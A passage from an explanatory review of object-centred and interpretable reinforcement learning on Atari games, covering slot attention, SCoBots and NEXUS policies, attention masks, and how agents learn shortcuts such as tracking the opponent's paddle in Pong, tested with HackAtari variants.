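After 10,000 steps, the agent averaged 137 in Breakout and 4,250 in Asterix, compared with 35 and 2,867 for a DQN agent after 100 million steps. In Pong, however, it scored −13.3, far below DQN's 15.1.

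The object features alone don't explain the successes. In a simulated task where the agent has to touch moving balls, the full system scored 103. An ordinary actor-critic agent given the same features scored 19, below the 29 of random play, despite having 50 times as much experience. The full system also assumed that objects affect each other only when they touch. This suits Breakout, where the ball has to hit something, better than Ms. Pac-Man, because a ghost matters long before it reaches the player and the agent plans only two actions ahead.

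### Discovering objects with slot attention

Unsupervised methods try to find objects without labels or game-specific rules, usually by training a network to rebuild an image from a few separate parts. SPACE, for example, rebuilds each frame from small object patches and a background, but it did poorly on Atari. Delfosse and colleagues compared methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 when the detections are perfect. They counted an object as found if its centre was within five pixels of where the colour method put it. SPACE averaged 31 over seven games and scored 0.4 in Ms. Pac-Man. Over the same seven games, a later method called SPOC averaged 77 and reading from memory averaged 94.

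Most recent work uses slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It divides an image among a fixed number of slots, each of which is a list of numbers meant to describe one object:

1. A network turns the image into a grid of patches, each described by a list of features that includes its position.
2. The slots start from random values.
3. The program scores how well each slot matches each patch.
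4. For each patch, a softmax over the slots turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, so the slots compete for the patch.
5. Each slot takes a weighted average of the patches, with weights proportional to its shares.
6. A small network updates the slot using this average, and steps 3 to 5 repeat a few times.
7. A decoder rebuilds the image from the slots, and training reduces the difference from the original.

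If mᵢⱼ is the score of patch i for slot j, and xᵢ is the patch's features after a learned transformation, steps 4 and 5 are

aᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(mᵢₗ), with the sum over all slots l

uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, with the sums over all patches i

Suppose two patches show a ghost and one shows a cherry. Slot A scores 2 on each ghost patch and 0 on the cherry, and slot B scores the reverse. Slot A then gets 88% of each ghost patch and 12% of the cherry, so its average after step 5 is 94% ghost. Slot A matches the ghost patches better in the next round and settles on the ghost.

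However, this procedure does not define what a ghost is. Training rewards any division that makes the image easy to rebuild, so a slot could hold two ghosts that tend to stay together, or a piece of wall. Small objects are especially easy to lose. A four-pixel dot is less than 0.1% of an 84 × 84 frame, so omitting it barely changes the reconstruction error, even if the agent needs that dot to finish the level.

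Slots also become a problem when there are many objects. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) use as many slots as the largest number of objects that can appear. A full maze in Ms. Pac-Man would need more than a hundred slots, and the computation their method requires grows with the square of the number of slots. With fewer slots, some dots would have to share one.

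Because of the random start, a slot can also hold the ghost in one frame and the cherry in the next. Vakhitov and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each frame's slots from those of the previous frame.

Even when a slot settles on one object, its attention may not cover the whole object. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) shows attention concentrated on small regions inside objects, while the masks that the decoder uses to rebuild the image come closer to the full outline. Computing object saliency by erasing only the area with high attention could therefore leave most of the object on the screen.

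Jaesik Yoon and colleagues studied in 2023 whether it helps to train an object finder before the agent starts learning. They built simple tasks in which the agent must reach or compare objects while ignoring distractors, and used a transformer to combine the slots for a PPO agent. Derstroff and colleagues cite the study among those reporting that object representations transfer well to new tasks or conditions.

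Later results make the advantage look less certain. Vakhitov and colleagues tested several agents on reaching for an object and on lifting a block with a robot arm. Their agent, ObjectZero, used pretrained slots and learned faster or scored higher than Yoon and colleagues' design did with the same slots. But it only matched EfficientZeroV2, a similar planning agent that does not represent objects separately. In these two tasks, how the agent learned and planned seems to have mattered more than whether it had slots.

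### What world models need from their objects

ObjectZero is one of several recent agents with an object-centred world model. A world model predicts what will happen after each action, so the agent can compare actions before taking one. An object-centred one predicts how each slot will change, instead of one description of the whole scene.

These predictions depend on the object finder, which often cannot improve once the agent starts learning. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) trains its finder on images from random play and then freezes it. If random play never reaches the second level of a game, the training images include none of that level's objects. The paper's agent, COMET, had a higher average score over eight tasks early in training than the agents it was compared with. But the paper chooses among three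 finders depending on the task, which suggests that no single one works well enough on every task.

Background can also be a problem because it usually takes up its own slot. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the full agent paid attention mainly to objects relevant to the task. When the researchers removed the step that filters out the background, the agent paid a lot of attention to the irrelevant background.

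The robot agents in *SOLD* (2025) learn slots and their movements from pixels alone, without labels. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2026) label a few frames by hand and use an existing video tracker to follow the objects. They acknowledge that the tracker's outlines can be noisy, but say it still follows the right objects. To reduce the effect of the noise, they give the agent features of each object instead of its outline. Rough outlines may be good enough for playing the game, but erasing an object to make a saliency map requires an accurate outline.

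## What explanation methods have been built on objects since?

Few researchers have since made saliency maps by erasing objects. Most later work that explains agents through objects trains a new agent with a policy that a person can read. The policy applies rules to named quantities, such as the distance to an enemy. These readable policies mostly grew out of other research. They need a good object detector, and they can contain too many rules for a person to read comfortably.

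### Who built on object saliency

Sundar's thesis extended object saliency to more games and more kinds of agent. Atrey and colleagues then tested the maps by altering games. Puri and colleagues used object saliency as a baseline for SARFA, their score for how much an object affects the choice between actions.

Beyond that, there is little sign of direct influence. Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, includes ten works on perturbation maps. Only three of them erase whole objects. These are the two original papers and one by Anderson and colleagues. That count is slightly too low, since Puri and colleagues also removed whole chess pieces. Still, half of the ten works use a blur.

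The same survey lists 88 works on interpretable policies and 32 on saliency maps of any kind. Some of the 88 are older than DQN, so research on interpretable policies did not start as a reaction to saliency maps.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoBots, agents that choose actions from relations between objects. It cites neither the 2017 nor the 2018 paper on object saliency. The idea came from concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first predict named properties, such as colour, and then choose a label from those properties alone. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2017 paper, but only as a way to find objects on the screen.

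A missing citation doesn't prove that nobody had read the earlier work, and there is at least one personal link. Katia Sycara co-wrote both original papers and a 2023 paper on concept bottlenecks for teams of agents. Delfosse and colleagues name the 2023 paper as one of the few earlier uses of concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning.

### How a SCoBot chooses an action

A SCoBot breaks the decision into stages, and a person can inspect the result of each one. In Skiing, where the player has to pass between pairs of flags, it works like this:

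1. **Objects.** A program finds the skier and the flags in the latest frames.
2. **Properties.** Each object gets a short list of properties, including its type, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position.
3. **Relations.** Fixed functions turn the properties into quantities such as distance and speed. If the skier is at x = 60 and the left flag is at x = 80, the signed horizontal distance is 20.
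4. **Decision tree.** The tree compares one quantity at a time with a threshold, and each answer leads to another comparison or to an action.

In one Skiing state, the deciding rule is to go right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels to the right of the skier. The flag is 20 pixels to the right, so the skier goes right. This makes sense because a skier that far to the left of the left flag would miss the gate.

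A small neural network first learns to play from the relations, using PPO. An algorithm called VIPER then trains the decision tree to imitate the network. This intermediate network is needed because the usual training methods make small adjustments to continuous weights, whereas a tree has hard yes-or-no splits.

The relations matter more to the tree than to the network. A tree given only the two positions could not test the distance between them in one step, so it would have to approximate the rule with a series of tests on each position. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees got worse in six of nine games, while the networks got noticeably worse in only one.

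Named quantities also make the agent easier to correct. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the agents then completed the level. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for being close to both flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed.

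These corrections need object positions but not a readable policy, because a program could compute the same rewards while a pixel agent trains.

### Scores with perfect and imperfect objects

Delfosse and colleagues read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. In the table, "guided" SCoBots have irrelevant quantities removed and, in some games, extra rewards added. The last two columns show PPO agents that learn from pixels. Those in the last column trained on an older version of the games, with clipped rewards and no random repeats of the previous action.

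| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Pixels | Pixels, older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
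| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

Unguided SCoBots at least match the pixel agents in every game but Freeway, where they are slightly behind. But the pixel agents in this comparison look unusually weak. On the older version, the same kind of agent scored five times as much in Asterix and almost 17 times as much in Kangaroo. SCoBots might also have scored more on that version, so the table supports the claim that readable agents can compete, but not that they are better. The large gain in Skiing comes from extra rewards that the pixel agents never received.

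Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built a SCoBot that finds objects itself, without access to the game's memory. They used the unsupervised object finder SPACE, with extra training on how objects move. A second program groups similar-looking patches into types, and a third tracks the objects between frames. They extracted a set of if-then rules, rather than a decision tree, from the network.

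The next table shows how much imperfect detection reduces performance and, separately, how much turning the network into rules does. It uses the settings that gave the best rules with detected objects.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| network, objects from memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| rules, objects from memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| network, detected objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| rules, detected objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
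| network, pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, both drops in score are modest. In Boxing, the network scores 28 points lower with detected objects, and the rules score another 13 points lower. The Pong result also depends on the settings. With the other three settings that Grandien and colleagues tried, the rules lost to the built-in opponent when they used detected objects, scoring between −3.2 and −7.6.

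Skiing was harder still, because the detector often mistook trees for the skier and did not report which way the skier was facing. The researchers left Skiing out of the playing tests, but the reason they gave was that its reward comes too late for agents to learn from, not that detection was poor.

An agent can learn to cope with some errors. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a detector that misses 5% of objects and gets positions wrong by about 3 pixels. Agents trained with these errors played about as well as agents trained without them in every game except Kangaroo. This test used the neural networks, not the trees. A tree may be more sensitive, since an error of 3 pixels can reverse the result of the skiing rule when the flag is about 15 pixels away.

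### Logic rules and equations

NUDGE, from *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023), represents its policy as logic rules. A trained neural policy guides the search for promising rules, and further training gives each rule a weight. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots enemies, one of NUDGE's rules is, in effect, to fire left if an enemy is visible at the same depth and the submarine is to the enemy's right and facing left.

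This is about as clear as a policy can be, but someone first has to define conditions such as "same depth" and "close by", and the agent can't learn a rule that needs an undefined condition. The paper acknowledges that the method can approximate a neural policy only if its language is expressive enough.

INSIGHT, from *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024), learns an equation that turns object coordinates into a score for each action. A network learns to predict the coordinates from the screen by imitating large vision models, and rewards from the game refine its predictions. This should help with objects that matter to play but are easy to miss. INSIGHT beat earlier agents with symbolic policies on nine Atari games and a driving task, which the paper attributes to better predictions for the objects that matter.

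A language model then describes the equations or a particular decision in words. The paper shows examples of these explanations but doesn't measure how accurate or useful they are. This gap is significant because a fluent description can be wrong about the equation. People also liked Lewis and colleagues' earlier captions for object saliency maps, but the captions didn't measurably help them.

INSIGHT's equations are hard to read. In the Pong policy that Emunds and colleagues print, even the shortest equation has seven terms, several of which multiply the height of one paddle by the height of the other at different moments. A careful reader can see that this equation leaves out the ball, but few people could say when it will favour its action.

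They also print a SCoBot's decision tree for Pong, which has about 30 leaves. Some of its tests make little physical sense, such as whether the player's vertical position minus the ball's horizontal position is below −1.20. At least four others make no difference, because both outcomes lead to the same action. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their own rules are numerous and long. Several rules with different actions can apply at once, so the agent chooses by majority vote, and a reader would have to count the votes to work out which action it takes.

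### NEXUS and rules for choosing skills

Emunds and colleagues think that policies become too long because they try to explain every joystick move. Their agent, NEXUS, leaves the joystick to neural networks called skills, each of which learns from its own reward. A short program decides at every step which skill is in control. In Seaquest, it works as follows:

- If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, go to the surface.
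- Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
- Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
- Otherwise, fight.

All the skills learn from the same play, including moves made while another skill was in control. The researchers also tried a version in which a network chooses the skill, and one in which rules narrow the options before a network chooses.

The program above has four branches and four conditions, compared with 16 rules and 46 conditions for NUDGE. The researchers calculate that a decision takes 3 checks on average, compared with 23.56 for NUDGE. This second comparison is less convincing because they assume that a reader goes through NUDGE's rules from the top and stops at the first match, although NUDGE weights its rules. They also treat every rule as equally likely to apply, and count "an enemy is close" as one check without including the code that defines "close".

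More importantly, NUDGE's rules explain why the submarine fires left, whereas the NEXUS program explains only why it is fighting, and a neural network chooses to fire left. Emunds and colleagues state this limit clearly.

The table compares NEXUS with other agents, using averages over training runs with different random seeds. PQN is a simplified relative of DQN that learns from many games in parallel, and BlendRL combines logic rules with a neural policy. Progress in Kangaroo is based on how many platforms the agent reached, and values above 100% presumably mean the agent went on to another level.

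| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers rescued | Kangaroo score | Kangaroo progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, rules choose | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules narrow the options | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| NEXUS, network chooses | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |

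PPO and PQN also received lists of objects in this experiment, so object inputs can't explain why NEXUS did better. The separate skills, each with its own reward, are the more likely reason, since NEXUS also did well when a network chose between them. The readable program therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly in Seaquest. In Kangaroo, it scored lower but climbed further up the platforms, although the scores varied widely between runs. NUDGE's results show that a clear policy can still play Seaquest very badly.

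A language model, GPT-4o, drafted the NEXUS program and the skill rewards from the game's manual, and the researchers then adjusted thresholds and priorities. When the rules alone choose the skill, they stay fixed during training. The program then accurately describes how the agent picks a skill, but it contains nothing the agent learned. Any strange habit the agent has picked up will be in the skills, so the program can't show it.

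### Attention inside the agent

Another approach keeps the screen image and builds the saliency map into the network. Saulières's examples include papers from 2019 by Mott and colleagues and by Nikulin and colleagues. An attention module gives each part of the image a weight, and the network relies more on the parts with high weights. The weights also serve as a heat map, so making the map doesn't require erasing anything or computing gradients.

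Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added this to A3C. Convolutional layers first turn the screen into a grid of features F. The module then computes a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each cell of the grid, and multiplies the two:

F′ = F · M

Only the masked features F′ go on to the output. The agent has one mask for its policy and another for its estimate of the state's value. Mott and colleagues' design, as Itaya and colleagues describe it, is more complicated. It generates queries about the image and produces separate attention maps for "what" and "where".

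Itaya and colleagues tested whether the policy mask matters by replacing it with 1 − M, so that the agent relied on whatever it had previously played down. The average score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 5,314 to 194, below the 248 of random play, and scores in the other five games fell by more than 90%. But a mask that explains nothing would probably also pass this test. If M were 0.9 everywhere, it would highlight no part of the screen, but inverting it would shrink every feature to a ninth of its usual size and probably ruin the agent's play. Shuffling the mask's values around the screen would have been a better control.

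The researchers also inserted objects into Seaquest's screen, which is object saliency in reverse. In the first test, they painted a fish back in after the agent had destroyed it. Both masks highlighted the fish, and the agent attacked it. In the second, they painted in a full oxygen gauge just before the submarine went up for air. It kept rising for two frames and then dived.

The gauge example shows why attention and influence are different, because the policy mask did not highlight the full gauge even though the gauge apparently changed what the agent did. The value mask highlighted the gauge only when the submarine began to dive. Itaya and colleagues conclude that the policy mask reflects the current decision and the value mask reflects the longer term. They may be right, but the agent also has a memory, so it may have taken two frames to stop acting on the low gauge. One example of each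 test is not enough to decide between these explanations.

An attention weight measures how much of the information at a location gets through, not how the rest of the network uses it. Suppose the mask is 0.9 at a ghost and 0.3 at a pellet. Without the mask, the ghost's features would add 0 to the output and the pellet's would add 10. With it, they add 0.9 × 0 = 0 and 0.3 × 10 = 3. The heat map would highlight the ghost, although only the pellet affects the output. Erasing each object in turn would show this, and also that the pellet's effect is positive, which the mask can't show. In a real agent, the result of erasing an object can be harder to predict, because erasing it also changes the mask and the features around it.

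Attention also has to be built into the agent from the start, which may improve play. In Seaquest, the agent with two masks averaged 6,702 points, against 2,728 without masks, because only the two-mask agent learned to refill its oxygen. However, the researchers reported only the best of five trained agents for each design, and the masks made little difference in most of the other games.

### Reading a policy or testing an agent

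A SCoBot that acts through its decision tree doesn't need a separate saliency map, because the tree's rules are the actual reasons for its actions. For example, the tree might send the skier right because a flag is more than 15 pixels away. Object saliency can't show with the same certainty how an agent uses an object, and the hole left by erasing an object from the image can make its results misleading.

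A tree or set of rules is certain to describe how the agent plays only if it chooses the agent's actions. If a neural network plays and the rules merely imitate it, they are a post-hoc explanation that could be wrong. In one of Grandien and colleagues' Pong settings, the network scored 16.8 with detected objects and the rules extracted from it scored −7.6, so those rules clearly don't describe how the network wins.

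Like an object-sensitive agent, a SCoBot needs its object detector for every move, so if the detector misses an enemy, the agent may walk into it. Emunds and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 10% of objects and misjudged positions by about 3 pixels. Seaquest agents trained on error-free object data lost much of their score, but NEXUS agents trained with the same errors lost only a little. In Kangaroo, the errors even improved scores, perhaps because they kept agents from relying on accidental patterns.

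Some games don't reduce well to a list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues mention Ms. Pac-Man, which isn't among their nine games. The agent has to navigate a maze that their concepts don't describe. Object saliency also leaves out the maze's walls, but the agent it explains can still see them.

A decision tree gives the exact conditions for an action, whereas object saliency measures how much each object is worth to the agent, but not the conditions under which that amount would change. Researchers could use both on the version of NEXUS in which a network makes the final choice of skill. To measure saliency, they could remove a diver from the list of objects and see how much the estimated value of each skill changes.

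There is little evidence yet that people can use these policies. Emunds and colleagues counted rules and left a user study for future work, as is common in the field. A short program is probably easier to follow than a decision tree with 30 leaves, but the experiments with saliency maps showed that people can badly misjudge what they have understood.

A readable policy also can't explain an existing agent. To find out why a trained DQN turned left, someone would have to train a SCoBot on the same game, and its tree would show why the SCoBot turned left, but the DQN might have done so for a different reason. Object saliency can be used to test the DQN directly.

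## Do object-centred inputs stop agents from relying on the wrong cue?

Object-centred inputs do not reliably stop an agent from relying on the wrong cue. They help a great deal when a game's colours change and much less when its rules change. The best-studied case is Pong, where agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Blanking out the background reduced this problem, while giving agents a list of object positions made it worse. But the list did help researchers find the problem, which they did by reading a policy that used named objects.

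### Winning at Pong without watching the ball

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

The computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so its paddle is almost always level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues, who introduced the readable SCoBots, had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996.

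That is close enough to play by. Positions on the court span about 156 pixels, and a paddle is 16 pixels tall. If the ball's height is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. The part that the opponent's height can't predict then has a standard deviation of

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

Half a paddle is 8 pixels, so an agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle will usually hit the ball. It earns about the same reward as an agent that uses the ball's position, so training does not favour either. The opponent's paddle is therefore a shortcut, a cue that is correlated with the right action in training but fails when conditions change.

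Delfosse and colleagues also suggest that agents prefer the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. This may be true of agents that learn from pixels, but it is a weaker explanation for SCoBots, which got object positions from the game's memory.

### How a decision tree exposed the shortcut

The researchers found the shortcut by reading a SCoBot's decision tree. In one Pong state, the agent's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This looked odd, so they examined how the opponent moves and found that it follows the ball.

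They then tested the idea on two modified versions of the game. In one, the opponent still plays but is invisible. In the other, called Lazy Enemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits the ball back. With the opponent invisible, both the SCoBots and the agents trained on pixels dropped to about the level of random play.

The lazy opponent is a fairer test than removing the opponent's paddle. A Pong screen with one paddle never occurs in training, so a network might fail on it because the image is unfamiliar. A screen with a motionless opponent looks normal. The game is also easier against a lazy opponent, which starts chasing each shot late.

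Saliency maps had not exposed the problem, and TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* concludes that "Heatmaps are not enough." Maps for pixel agents highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent, so the agent seemed to watch the ball and aim past the opponent.

The maps correctly marked the opponent as important, but people misinterpreted why. Object saliency has the same limitation, because a large value for the opponent is consistent with both aiming past it and copying it. Comparing actions could have helped. If an agent ignores the ball, erasing the ball should leave the gap between the values of "up" and "down" unchanged, while erasing the opponent should change it.

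### Three ways to correct it

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. Because they don't see the opponent, they can't aim away from it, but they can win with steep shots that are hard to reach.

This design guarantees success against the invisible opponent, because hiding an object that the agent never receives doesn't change its input. The agents also won ordinary Pong, which is more informative because it means that the ball alone is enough to play well. But a person had to know which object to delete, and in a game where the opponent's position matters more, deleting it would also remove information that the agent needs.

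A second correction leaves the opponent in place and adds a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues introduced this reward because points are rare early in training. A random agent needed about 2,230 steps to win a point, while an agent just starting to learn with the extra reward made a winning shot about every 820 steps. They also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent.

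The third correction is to train on the altered game. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained pixel agents against the lazy opponent. These agents averaged 18.1 against it, compared with −12.6 for agents trained on ordinary Pong. The same kind of network can therefore learn to follow the ball from pixels if following the opponent doesn't work during training.

### How HackAtari changes a game

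HackAtari is a set of altered Atari games, with 50 variations of 16 games in its first version. The games' original source code isn't openly available, so HackAtari changes them by overwriting the console's memory while they run, using OCAtari's record of which bytes hold which object's properties.

In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Another group of bytes controls how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line.

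Pong is harder to modify because two bytes, 21 and 50, hold the opponent's position, and only overwriting byte 21 moves the paddle. The game replaces the value of byte 50 at the next step. To make the opponent lazy, HackAtari compares the ball's last two positions to find its direction. Whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, HackAtari resets the opponent to the position from which it hit the ball.

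Other changes, such as switching to a different maze, happen once, when a game starts. A third type changes the reward. In every case the original game draws the screen, so the image has no holes or smears from editing.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues compared pixel agents trained with PPO with people who had practised on the original games. The table shows average scores from three trained agents and at least three people per game.

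| Change | Agent, original game | Agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
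| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The agents got worse in every row of the table, while the people got worse only in Boxing. But the people were poor at Pong to begin with, and against the lazy opponent the agents did about as badly as the people, so the striking result is the size of the agents' drop.

The Kangaroo row is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because agents trained on the altered version also scored 0. The agents seem to have learned to earn points only by punching monkeys, and the altered version has no monkeys.

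### Six inputs against a lazy opponent

Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari to test whether the type of input affects whether agents rely on the shortcut. They also trained their agents with PPO, using only ordinary Pong, and gave each agent plain pixels, an object vector or one of the four masked images they call OCCAM. Agents with each of the six input types scored a perfect 21 on ordinary Pong.

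The table gives interquartile means from three agents per input. In the last column, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action.

| Input | Lazy opponent | 95% interval | Hidden opponent | Lazy opponent, with repeated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixels | −4.4 | −11 to 0 | – | −7.1 |
| object masks | 20.0 | 20 to 20 | 21.0 | 12.1 |
| binary masks | 11.3 | −2 to 20 | 21.0 | 11.6 |
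| class masks | 8.3 | 3 to 14 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| planes | 12.4 | −1 to 20 | 21.0 | 16.9 |
| object vector | −21.0 | −21 to −21 | −20.9 | −19.3 |

All four masked inputs did better than pixels against the lazy opponent, with or without repeated actions. The object vector did worst. Agents given the ball's exact coordinates lost every point once the opponent stopped moving.

How much the masks help is less certain. The intervals for binary masks and planes run from just below zero to 20, which suggests that some of the three agents took the shortcut and others didn't. The ranking also changes, with object masks first without repeated actions and planes first with them, while class masks score only about zero. It would take many more trained agents to say which mask is best.

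Hiding the opponent gives a cleaner result. Agents using any of the four masked inputs still scored 21, so they clearly don't need to see the opponent. Oddly, three of them lost many points to a lazy one. They may use the opponent's position when it is visible and rely on the ball when it isn't. Or the lazy opponent may return the ball from unfamiliar places. Hiding the opponent doesn't change how it plays, so the rallies can stay familiar.

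The learning algorithm may matter as much as the input. Blüml and colleagues also tested pixel agents that other researchers had trained, including DQN and C51. C51 is a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single average. It scored 18.0 against the lazy opponent, close to the best mask's score, while DQN scored 3.4. With repeated actions, C51 scored only 1.3 against the lazy opponent, but it also scored only 10.8 in ordinary Pong, so it lost far fewer points than the PPO agent did.

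### Does the fix need named objects?

Blüml and colleagues say their results contradict the SCoBots paper. According to them, that paper claimed that solving the Pong problem requires symbolic extraction, which means turning the screen into named objects with listed properties. They argue that masks and an ordinary convolutional network are enough. The dispute is partly within one research group, since Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting co-wrote both papers.

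The SCoBots paper makes a somewhat narrower claim. Delfosse and colleagues argue that readable agents are important for identifying such problems, which they show a person can then correct. They don't show that other methods would fail, and their extra reward for staying level with the ball could also be used to train a pixel agent.

Blüml and colleagues are right that symbolic extraction isn't necessary. Masked agents did much better without it, and so did C51 on plain pixels. It isn't sufficient either. The SCoBots' performance collapsed until someone deleted the opponent from their list of objects, and the object vector produced the worst results.

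But unlike the decision tree, a binary mask doesn't show whether a particular agent follows the ball or the opponent, and the wide intervals mean that the answer can differ between agents trained in the same way. Someone still has to suspect the shortcut and build a game that tests for it. The researchers knew to try a lazy opponent because they had read the tree.

The explanation for why masks help is also incomplete. Blüml and colleagues point out that convolutional filters respond to small neighbourhoods. The ball touches the agent's paddle while the opponent is on the far side of the screen, so the network should find it easier to connect the paddle with the ball than with the opponent. This could explain why the vector did so badly, since a list of numbers has no neighbourhoods. But the pixel agents also used convolutional filters and still took the shortcut. Pong's background is nearly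 plain, so the masks remove very little. Perhaps they make the tiny ball stand out more, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### New colours and new rules

The other 11 games in the study show a clearer pattern than Pong. Each cell in the next table gives the score in the original game and then in the altered one, both without repeated actions. The first four changes affect only how the game looks, and the last three affect how it plays.

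| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| Boxing, new colours | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
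| Freeway, stopped cars | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |

New colours ruined the pixel agents' performance in Boxing and River Raid but hardly affected agents that saw only white boxes, which look the same whatever colour the objects are. Object masks keep the objects' appearance, so they protected agents less well, and in Freeway they didn't help at all.

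Much of this robustness comes from the detector. OCAtari can read positions from the game's memory, so it can find a black car as easily as a yellow one. A detector that relies on particular colours could miss the recoloured cars, and the agent would then walk into traffic that its input didn't show.

Amidar shows how labelling objects by type can hurt an agent's performance. When pigs replaced the usual enemies, the pixel agent's score barely changed, but the agent with planes lost about 80% of its score. The program probably put the pigs in a plane that had been empty throughout training. Agents using binary masks, which don't record object types, were unaffected.

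Almost all the agents failed when the rules changed. In the altered Freeway, all the cars stop at the edge of the screen, so the chicken only has to walk straight up. Agents with object masks, binary masks or vectors never got across. Agents with pixels or planes scored little better, with intervals from 0 to 20. These agents had evidently learned to time their moves by the traffic rather than to cross whenever the way is clear.

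The algorithm again made a large difference, and in this game a better one helped far more than any of the object-centred inputs. Using plain pixels, C51 scored 33 with stopped cars, nearly the same as its usual 34. In the tests with repeated actions, a variant of DQN called MDQN scored 40, more than it did with traffic.

In River Raid, the masks hurt performance when the river was altered to run straight, with a constant width and no forks. The pixel agents lost 15% of their score, while the masked agents lost between 63% and 67%. The masks leave out the river banks, so the masked agents could not see that the course had changed. DQN agents with pixels improved, from 8,987 to 13,066, presumably because a straight river is easier to fly along.

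The same thing may have happened in Ms. Pac-Man, where the masks also leave out the maze walls. But the pixel agents could see the walls and did just as badly in the second maze, so seeing the walls is not enough for an agent that has only ever needed one route.

Blüml and colleagues accept most of this. They conclude that removing irrelevant detail protects agents against visual changes but is not enough when the game's logic changes. They also say the effect on shortcuts is inconsistent across games.

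### Making games easier

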